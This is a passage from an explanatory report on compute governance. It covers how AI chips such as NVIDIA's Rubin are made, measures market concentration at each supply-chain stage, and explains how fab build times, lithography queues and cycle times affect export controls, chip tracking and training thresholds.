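# How compute governance depends on slow and concentrated chip supply chains

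## What compute governance is and how AI chips are made

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, tracking or licensing the chips it runs on. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A lever is any rule or mechanism that acts on compute. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) raised the possibility of governing AI through its hardware when most reports on AI mentioned computing power only in passing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the case for compute governance at length.

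People who expect these levers to work usually point out that advanced chips are slow to make and pass through a few firms. Both conditions could change. Fabrication could speed up, one company could take over several stages, or more countries could learn the difficult parts. How much a lever would then weaken depends on which part of the supply chain it relies on.

### One chip, from drawing to data centre

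The Rubin GPU, designed by the Californian company NVIDIA, is a convenient example of how AI chips are made. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many calculations at the same time, which suits computer graphics and neural networks. Systems built around Rubin were entering full production in May 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) promised first shipments for the autumn.

Engineers first write down what the chip must do, turn that into an abstract model of its logic, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert the model into a physical layout. For a leading AI chip this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The layout suits only one manufacturing process, and designers need the factory's data for that process, called a process design kit, to draw it. They therefore commit to a manufacturer long before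 the first chip exists and cannot switch without redrawing much of the work. Engineers call sending the finished files to the factory "tape-out". NVIDIA's Rubin chips had taped out by 2025, when the company's finance chief told investors that they were "in fab", according to *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* in Tom's Hardware.

A fab is a chip factory, and a foundry is a firm that makes chips designed by others. NVIDIA is "fabless", meaning it owns no fab, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the Taiwanese firm TSMC and the South Korean firm Samsung as foundries it uses. The opposite is vertical integration, where one firm or group carries out several stages, from design through fabrication to the data centre. Intel and Samsung have long kept design, fabrication and packaging in-house, and MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* notes that the industry calls such firms "integrated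 device manufacturers".

TSMC makes Rubin on what it calls a 3-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of technology, or "node". A smaller number still means a more advanced process, but as Sastry and colleagues point out, the number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.

Fabrication begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a stencil-like plate called a photomask, develops the coating like a photograph, and etches away whatever the coating leaves bare. It repeats this layer by layer over hundreds of steps, making the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. Projecting the pattern is called lithography. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength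 of 13.5 nanometres and print finer features in fewer steps. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. A fab without them can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but the process is significantly less efficient.

Some of the chips on every wafer are defective. The share that work is called the yield, which matters when estimating a country's chip output from its wafers. Each Rubin GPU has two compute dies (a die is a single rectangle of silicon cut from the wafer). If a wafer held 60 such dies and 42 worked, the yield would be 70% and the wafer would supply 21 GPUs. At a yield of 35%, it would supply ten, with the same machines and nearly the same spending.

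The processor also needs memory close by, because waiting for data slows it down. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies, with vertical connections running through the silicon. Most leading AI chips use it, and only three companies make it at a competitive scale, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND. Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM.

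Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM in one device. NVIDIA uses TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), in which the parts sit side by side on a slab of silicon, the interposer, that carries signals between them. A shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when the dies and memory are ready. In late 2025 TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer of Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. All of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan at the time, so American-made wafers would probably still be shipped there for packaging until a partner's plant opened in 2027 or 2028, according to the trade news site I-Connect007.

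After packaging, the work spreads across many companies and countries again. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron mount the GPUs in servers and the servers in racks. In Rubin's main product, NVIDIA links 72 GPUs in one rack so tightly that software can treat them as a single processor. More than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to these systems. The racks go to data centres, whose owners may use them or, as cloud providers, rent them out by the hour.

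The chain therefore has many firms at its end but few in the middle. A chokepoint is a stage whose few suppliers cannot be replaced quickly. A stage with one supplier is not a chokepoint if ten other firms could do the job next month. Some chokepoints are not well known. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* lists wafer bonders, ion implanters and ArF scanners (a type of DUV machine) among inputs that very few countries provide.

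### Why compute, and not data or talent

Developing AI takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to put them together. Sastry and colleagues compared these four inputs as targets for government action and singled out compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Detectable means that large-scale use of compute is hard to hide. One example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw 25.5 megawatts, not including cooling, storage or networking. NVIDIA now sells equipment for sites with a million GPUs. Satellite images can show a building and a power line, but most large data centres do ordinary computing, so an outsider needs the owner's records, or something like them, to learn what the chips inside are doing. A determined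 state could also build underground.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict a new method of encryption. But this power belongs to the chip's holder, so a government that wants to use it has to act before delivery or go through the owner afterwards. This is one reason so much policy applies at the point of sale.

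Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their performance, which they cannot do with talent. US export rules rely on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. For training, Rubin performs up to 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 140,000. Blackwell's 10,000 trillion gives 40,000. Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount of compute. Any such total depends on which type of calculation is used to compare the chips. By NVIDIA's own peak figures, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell on 4-bit training but only about 1.8 times as fast on 32-bit matrix calculations.

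The last property, concentration, strengthens the other three and is the most vulnerable to change. If there were a hundred independent fabs in thirty countries, a big cluster would still draw 25 megawatts and its owner could still shut it down, but officials could no longer learn where new chips went from a short list of factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks this is already a race, because the period of concentrated manufacturing is narrowing while the most useful monitoring hardware still needs years of development.

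Compute governance also has limits unrelated to chip manufacturing. Barnett (2026) stresses in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Controls on compute therefore restrict the development of powerful models more than their use. Small specialised models can also be dangerous without needing much compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may one day use other types of compute.

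### The four levers, and what "slow" means for each

Chip sales controls ban the sale of powerful chips to certain buyers or require a licence for each sale. They can also cover renting the same chips through the cloud. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs these controls.

Tool controls apply earlier in the supply chain, to the lithography machines, software and other inputs a country needs to make its own chips. Controls on HBM belong in the same category, since a buyer can use separately purchased memory to finish a domestically made processor.

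Officials can use chip tracking to learn where chips are and sometimes what they are being used for. Tracking methods include registers of production and ownership, such as the supply registry and chain of custody in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and checks on a chip's location or workload.

Licences and training thresholds apply to developers. A licence is permission that a developer must get before going further, and a training threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply.

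Chip supply chains are slow in three ways, and each helps these levers differently. Cycle time is how long it takes to go from starting a wafer to having a finished, packaged chip. Build time is how long it takes to construct and equip a fab and bring it to useful output. Replacement time is how long it takes a party cut off from a supplier to become able to do without it.

When a government bans AI chip sales to a country that buys all its AI chips abroad, the ban's strength depends on replacement time, which is how long the country would need to make comparable chips with its own machines. It depends hardly at all on cycle time, which is how long a foundry takes to finish chips, or on build time, which is how long a fab takes to build. In an invented example, cycle time is four months, build time is three years and replacement time is eight years. If foundries cut cycle time to two months,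 their other customers get their orders sooner, but the banned country still gets nothing. If builders halve build time, the country can have its building early, but it still has no lithography machines to put inside, so its replacement time stays close to eight years. The ban weakens only if the country's engineers produce working machines ahead of schedule, which can happen even if nothing changes at foundries abroad.

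Cycle time matters when a rule is about to take effect. With two months' notice and a four-month cycle, a buyer who rushes to order can get only chips already in production or in stock before the rule starts. If the cycle were one month, the buyer could order new chips and receive them in time. A register of new chips relies instead on build time, since inspectors have years to notice a fab that takes years to build. Replacement time can be much shorter than build time, because a designer whose foundry drops it may find another with spare capacity, and then most of the delay comes from redrawing the chip's design.

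Levers on production have another limit, which is that they affect the flow of new chips but not the stock already installed. If a country owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and buys 50,000 a year, a perfect ban on new chips would not reduce its stock. After two years it would still have roughly 100,000, instead of the 200,000 it would have had without the ban. Barnett judges that tracking new chips as they leave the factories is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

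### Four questions to put to any lever

1. Which firms must cooperate? Naming them is more useful than saying that supply is concentrated. A tool control may need a handful of equipment makers, while customer checks on rented compute need every cloud provider large enough to matter, including those that would welcome the business others turn away.

2. Which state can compel those firms? Washington can give NVIDIA orders directly. TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers answer first to other governments, so a lever that needs them also needs diplomacy, or some hold over them such as American parts in their products. If one of those governments changes its mind, the lever can fail with the supply chain as concentrated as ever.

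3. How long would the target need to do without them? This is replacement time, and the answer should cover the whole job. A country that masters lithography and cannot get enough HBM has not replaced its suppliers. One that can make do with older chips in larger numbers may already have done so for some purposes.

4. What sign would show the lever failing? It should be something an observer could see, agreed in advance. For sales controls it might be banned chips turning up in the target's data centres, and for tool controls a rising output of advanced wafers from fabs that were supposed to lack the machines. A register is in trouble when factories' shipments exceed the chips that owners can produce for inspection. Thresholds fail more quietly. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability, by between threefold and sixtyfold a year in the estimates Barnett collects, so the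 sign to watch for is a model trained below the line that can do what only models above it could do before. Even at threefold, a training run that sits nine times over the threshold today could slip under it in about two years, with no new fab anywhere.

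## How to measure concentration in the chip supply chain

To find out which firms a lever needs, an analyst has to go through the supply chain stage by stage. The analyst lists the stages and the tools and materials each one uses, counts the suppliers, and finds their market shares, recording the date of the figures and what counts as the market. The analyst then checks whether other firms could expand and which government can compel each supplier.

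### The concentration index

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Because squaring gives large firms most of the weight, missing data on small firms hardly changes the index.

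Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an article for the Emerging Technology Observatory, gives EV Group of Austria 83% of the market for wafer bonders, the machines that join wafers together, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany 13%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares. These two firms contribute 6,889 and 169, or 7,058 together, and the remaining 4% can add at most 16, if a single firm holds all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 1.4.

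Those shares are several years old, and the Observatory has since updated most of its data to 2024. Global Info Research's *Global Wafer Bonder Market 2024 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* puts the same two firms' 2019 shares at 55% and 22%, for an index of roughly 3,600. These figures come from a vendor's advertisement for a report, so they deserve less trust, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the exact number. Both estimates show a highly concentrated market led by EV Group.

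The definition of the market can matter even more. TSMC had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, followed by Samsung with 6%, China's SMIC with 5%, Taiwan's UMC with 4% and the American firm GlobalFoundries with 3%. The index is about 5,700, up from about 5,200 five quarters earlier. TrendForce's estimate of 72.5% for the second quarter, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is within a point of Counterpoint's for that quarter. But in *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44% of a wider market in 2026. Counterpoint (2026) also tracks a "Foundry 2.0" market, which includes chipmakers with their own fabs, packaging firms and photomask makers.

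Neither figure suits AI, because both include chips made on old processes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of fabrication at the advanced nodes used for AI chips, which it takes to be 3 to 5 nanometres. At that share, TSMC alone adds 8,100 to the index, compared with 5,625 in the ordinary foundry market and 1,936 in the wide one.

### Six stages compared

EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the three HBM makers' shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which add up to 101%. Nobody publishes a comparable share for AI chip design, so the table instead uses NVIDIA's share of the world's HBM at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

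| Stage | Suppliers and shares | Index | Government with first say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC about 90% | at least 8,100 | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, nearly all | near 10,000 | Taiwan |
| Chip design software | American firms 96% (older data) | at least 9,200, by country | United States |
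| AI chip design | NVIDIA over 75%, by HBM used | at least 5,600 | United States |

The table leaves out whether anyone else could expand, and the answers differ a good deal.

ASML has no close competitor. Nikon of Japan makes older DUV machines, and in Lin's figures it has a 9% share of the most capable type, ArF immersion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Dutch share of all lithography tools grew by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 79%, while China's share barely changed.

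TSMC has rivals with leading-edge fabrication technology but not its production volume. Intel and Samsung had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Yet Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found no other foundry with competitive volume at equivalent nodes. Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to raise its 2-nanometre yield to win orders, and Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 6.9% to 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026. A chip designer that lost access to TSMC could find a suitable process elsewhere, but probably not enough wafers. TSMC is also building fabs outside Taiwan, which gives other governments some control over part of its output.

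HBM has the lowest index in the table, yet buyers still cannot get enough of it. The three makers do compete, and Samsung's share rose by 12 points in one quarter. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in third-quarter HBM sales, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein derived it from Korean export statistics. Competition has not ended the shortage, however. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for that quarter and has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Buyers with money can at least wait for supply from any of the three makers, but Huawei became short of HBM because all three must refuse it and it had nowhere else to go.

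TSMC has a near-total share of CoWoS partly because CoWoS is the name of its own packaging method, and Intel and Samsung have methods of their own. TSMC's capacity has also grown quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. Zeng reports a target of 125,000. CoWoS packaging is about as concentrated as EUV lithography, but its supply can grow much faster.

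The 96% American share of design software probably overstates American control. Lin points out that software is easier to transfer and use than a machine, and that many countries design logic chips despite this share. Newcomers with money can enter chip design, as Google and Amazon have done with AI chips mainly for their own data centres. NVIDIA's lead also depends on how much high-bandwidth memory and packaging it can buy.

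When a policy needs a government's consent, concentration by country is more relevant than concentration by firm, however hard that country's firms compete with each other. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and marks an input most strongly when one country's firms hold more than 75% of the market. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets that threshold because the two South Korean makers, Samsung and SK hynix, together hold 83%. Calculating HBM's Herfindahl-Hirschman index from country shares instead of firm shares raises it from about 3,900 to about 7,200.

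Counting suppliers by headquarters can also mislead. Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but E-Town, a Beijing investment company, bought it in 2016. Lin lists it among the American suppliers of rapid thermal processing tools, while CSET includes its dry stripping tools, which remove leftover light-sensitive coating, in China's 35% share of that market. Washington can stop exports from Mattson's American sites and Beijing has influence through the owner, so assigning the company to either country alone leaves out the other's influence.

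### Who uses the parts, and which stage binds

Supplier shares do not show which stage limits the number of AI chips. To investigate this, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of three components went to the four largest AI chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with the number of chips each company sold. The companies do not publish this, so it inferred the number largely from revenue and estimated prices. It added the parts and unfinished chips that NVIDIA and AMD held in inventory. Then it converted chips into components, using the size of each die, the amount of HBM, the number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer and the yields.

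On the supply side, the paper divided TSMC's revenue at each advanced node by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to cover other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it estimated monthly capacity by interpolating between analysts' year-end figures, which gave roughly 50,000 wafers a month, or 580,000 to 625,000 over the year. It put the HBM market at about $31.6 billion, based on Micron's statements about the market's size.

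A chip that ships in December used its logic die about 16 weeks earlier and its packaging slot about eight weeks earlier, so Epoch AI moved each supply window back by the corresponding lag. It then ran the calculation many times, drawing every uncertain input from a range each time, and reported the median.

The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. If they had wanted more chips immediately, taking all the remaining CoWoS capacity would have let them make at most about 11% more (100 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.11). By outbidding makers of phone and PC chips, they could in principle have obtained enough logic dies for about eight times as many. Packaging and memory were therefore the binding stages, meaning the ones that limited total output.

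The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared packaging use with capacity, so a share above 90% means little capacity was left. It compared HBM use with HBM sales, and since makers produce HBM almost entirely for AI chips, those four buyers would have a high share of sales even in a glut. Better signs of a memory shortage are that all three makers have effectively sold out and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

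The stage that limits chip production also changes over time. In the components explorer that Epoch AI released in May 2026, packaging is the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM becomes the main limit during 2025. By then TSMC had expanded CoWoS enough to bring the four designers' share down to 80–85%. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and logic to become a more serious limit as NVIDIA's Rubin moves AI demand to the 3-nanometre process. Counterpoint Research already reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full in the third quarter of 2026.

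These are estimates with known gaps. The Epoch AI documentation for the explorer lists Huawei, Cambricon, Meta and Microsoft among the designers it does not track. The ranges are wide enough that in about 5% of the model's runs for 2025, the four tracked designers used more HBM than the world produced. However, the annual totals agree with several independent analysts' figures, and some of the unassigned HBM has a plausible explanation. The share that went to none of the tracked designers jumped to about 38% in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM ahead of American export controls.

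The binding stage, the one that limits production at a given time, is not necessarily a chokepoint. EUV machines did not limit AI chip production in 2025, but a country that cannot buy them still cannot replace them. Packaging limited everyone, and TSMC eased that limit within about a year. Packaging is still a practical place for a government to count new AI chips, because nearly everything that goes through CoWoS is an AI chip, while close to nine in ten advanced logic dies are for something else.

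### Where the counting goes wrong

A high market share does not always create a chokepoint. Japanese firms have 88% of the market for wafer handlers, which contributes 7,744 to the index, more than the whole score for wafer bonders. But handlers are relatively simple machines, and Lin notes that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them. If Japan stopped selling them, buyers could turn to these other producers, which could probably expand.

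The speed of past changes in market share can help identify such cases. China's share of the tools that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, almost entirely because of one company, Hwatsing. Its share of linear and discrete test tools rose 24 percentage points in five years and is now 69%. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up films almost atom by atom, China still has less than 1%. CSET warns that market share is a lagging indicator and that its data omit tools a conglomerate builds only for its own use. A Chinese company could have a working machine for some time before any of these numbers changed.

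Analysts also overlook small suppliers far upstream. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96% of the machines that coat wafers for advanced lithography. The market for dry stripping tools was worth about $300 million in 2024, roughly a sixtieth of the market for dry etching tools. Ranking inputs by revenue would put stripping tools near the bottom, although a fab needs both kinds of tool.

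Epoch AI's three component shares would not show a shortage of ABF substrates, the layered bases on which finished packages sit, because Epoch counts substrates among a chip's auxiliary costs. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) identified these substrates as an additional bottleneck in advanced packaging. Taiwanese prices were still well below their 2022 peak, so the shortage may have been mild.

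Forgetting that other states have chokepoints too is the mistake with the largest political consequences. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used "chokepoints" to mean inputs that China needs for advanced chips and can buy only from the United States and its allies. It recommended export controls on those inputs and discussed American reliance on Chinese raw materials only in an appendix. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). That share adds at least 8,100 to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated by country, the same figure as for TSMC's share of leading-edge fabrication.

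China has used this position in two sets of controls. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration tightened its restrictions on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation. In April 2025, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. That October it added five more, along with some processing technology, and extended the rules to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done with its own chip rules.

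After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended its October rare-earth rules and its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and other materials for a year, until November 2026. It later extended both suspensions by only two months. The rare-earth rules are now suspended until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the 2024 ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

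Much of China's export control system has stayed in force throughout. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025. General licensing of the other minerals and a ban on sales to American military users also remain, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, Alaska Native News, 2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. A government thinking of tightening chip controls at the end of 2026 has to plan for both suspensions lapsing within weeks.

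## How to measure the time the supply chain takes

Market shares show who could refuse to supply a buyer, but how long the refusal would hurt depends on the time the supply chain takes. Published durations are hard to compare because people start and stop counting at different points, so a duration is of little use unless both points are given. One fab builder counts from the first permit application, another from the first concrete, and a chief executive may count until the fab runs at full volume.

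### Building a fab

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measures the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years, not including permits and design. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, includes both in its figures. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives the average for Taiwan, and Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures for the United States and Europe.

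| Place | VerWey: construction start to production | Exyte: permits and design included |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 642 days (21 months), 2010–2020 | 19 months, to handover |
| China | 675 days (22 months), 2010–2020 | not given |
| United States | 918 days (30 months), 2010–2020 | 38 months, to first wafers |
| Europe | 690 days (23 months), 1990–2020, with the Middle East | 34 months |

Exyte's figure for Taiwan is shorter than VerWey's, even though it includes permits and VerWey's does not, because the two have different end points. Exyte stops counting when the builder hands over the fab, and VerWey stops when production starts, so Exyte's figure probably leaves out some of the work of installing and testing machines.

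American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s. They took longer in the 2010s, when companies started fewer than half as many. China had 14 fab projects in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to builders not working around the clock. Presidential advisers found in 2017 that permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

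VerWey notes that foreign firms such as Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese average mostly shows how fast builders work there when the owner can buy any machine it wants. VerWey left out expansions of existing fabs, which are often quicker to build.

A new fab takes time to reach its planned output after it starts production. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. During the ramp, engineers raise the yield and the number of wafers to the planned level. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years, which also covers developing a new process.

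TSMC's current projects roughly fit this pattern. In Arizona, the building for its second fab was complete by April 2026, and volume production will begin in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production in the first half of 2028. The time from announcement to production is only 15 to 20 months, not including the ramp, which suggests that TSMC had already prepared the site.

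Production ramps can go badly even for a company that knows the process. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech, took four years to reach normal operation, and its margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan.

### Waiting for lithography machines

Customers wait more than a year to receive an EUV machine after ordering it, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Assembly and testing at ASML account for only part of the wait. Until recently they took about 22 weeks, and in July 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company was trying to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. If parts arrive on time, an assembly bay that finished about 2.4 machines a year (52 ÷ 22) would then finish about 3.4, or roughly 40% more. ASML (2026) plans a smaller capacity increase of 30% for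 2027, from around 65 standard EUV machines this year to about 85.

Customers spend most of their wait for an ASML machine in a queue. By July ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 output and had a substantial number of orders for 2028. Its chief executive told analysts that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 or even 2030. A new customer ordering at the end of 2026 would probably get its first machine in 2028 at the earliest, even if ASML could assemble one in a week.

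TSMC is in a better position. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* that in early June Wei listed equipment among the bottlenecks facing the whole industry. Six weeks later TSMC's finance chief said that the company expected no bottleneck in its own expansion, because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements can be true if TSMC, as the largest customer, has reserved its place in the queue and others have not. For a buyer that ASML is not allowed to sell to, the relevant comparison is the decades that EUV took to develop, not the length of the queue.

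### From wafer to packaged chip

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to packaging a finished Ascend chip, Huawei's AI processor, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports both numbers without the method, so they are best used as rough guides.

Other evidence suggests that three months is too short for the newest chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that a finished logic wafer leaves the fab about 10 weeks before the chip's sale, with a range of 8 to 14. Three months is 13 weeks, which would leave only three weeks for the hundreds of steps that make the wafer, and that is hard to believe. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts up to the sale and JP Morgan only to the packaged chip. The rest probably comes from differences between products,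 since TSMC's older processes need fewer steps than the 3-nanometre process used for Rubin. A cycle time of four to six months for a current NVIDIA chip would fit Epoch AI's assumptions better.

A longer production cycle does not by itself reduce the number of chips a fab makes per month, but it leaves more of them unfinished at any moment. Huawei reportedly aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, or 62,500 a month if output were even. At that rate, an eight-month cycle would have 500,000 chips in production at once, compared with about 190,000 for a three-month cycle. If SMIC stopped starting new wafers, Huawei would keep receiving chips for up to eight months, as long as it had memory to put in them.

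Slow cycles also delay learning. An engineer who changes an early step sees the full effect on yield only when the wafer is finished, so an eight-month cycle allows one and a half rounds of changes a year, compared with four for a three-month cycle. Tests on unfinished wafers narrow this gap, but a slow cycle still makes it harder for SMIC to increase the number of good dies it gets from each wafer, which is substantially lower than TSMC's at equivalent nodes.

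### Adding packaging and memory

Packaging capacity can grow faster than fab capacity. Based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's year-end ranges, CoWoS packaging capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024, when packaging was the main shortage, and by a factor of 1.9 in 2025. It should reach about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 1.4 times the level a year earlier.

Memory makers can increase HBM output fairly soon by converting lines that make ordinary memory, but growth beyond that requires new fabs, which take longer. The HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in 2025, partly because of prices. Conversion reduces the total supply of memory because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. Ten wafers moved to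 HBM therefore yield only as many gigabytes as 2.5 to 3.3 wafers of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and SK hynix's chief executive has said that the shortage could last until 2030.

### Why chipmakers expand slowly

Some of this slowness comes from construction and physics, and some from chipmakers deciding not to start building. CNAS puts a good deal of weight on the second cause. Chipmakers have to commit billions of dollars years before they know what demand will be, and they have misjudged it before. During the pandemic, car and electronics makers cancelled orders, could not get chips when the economy recovered, and then ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be safe. Chipmakers built for the inflated orders and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses.

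Memory makers have had the hardest time. The industry went from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones, and the others' failures have made the survivors wary. TSMC has been wary too. Wei said of AI demand in January 2026, "I'm also very nervous about it."

CNAS compares capital spending before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. TSMC and the major memory makers spent less in 2023 and in 2024 than they had in 2022, while their customers' spending on AI was rising fast. Because a fab takes two to four years to build, the lower spending in those years limits supply in 2026. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from about 70% full in early 2025 to at or above full capacity by the end of the year, with engineers postponing maintenance to produce more wafers. Customers have reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC has not begun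 to build.

CNAS's account is persuasive on spending, which comes from company filings. It is weaker on how long the shortage will last, because much of that evidence comes from executives who want more chips or who sell them. CNAS also argues for tighter export controls, and a severe shortage helps its case. It interprets Wei's remarks in April to mean that supply will not meet demand until 2027. When an analyst on that call asked for a date, Wei gave none and said he expected supply to stay very tight.

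Chipmakers' caution about investing is also easier to change than the time it takes to build a fab. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years combined, and it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. A state-backed foundry may not need much confidence in future demand to invest. SMIC plans to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. State money can remove the hesitation before such a project, but SMIC must still build the fabs, install the machines and raise the yield.

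### The critical path

Adding up all the durations above would overstate how long a new fab takes, since a company does many of the jobs at the same time. Project managers look for the critical path, the chain of jobs that takes the longest when each has to wait for the one before. When jobs run in parallel, only the longest one counts.

Suppose that a company needs 10 months for permits and design and then 20 for construction. On the first day it also orders its lithography machines, which arrive after 24 months, and sends engineers to train at another fab for 18. Once it has the building, the machines and the people, installation takes 8 months and the ramp 18. These numbers are invented but close to the real ones. The total is

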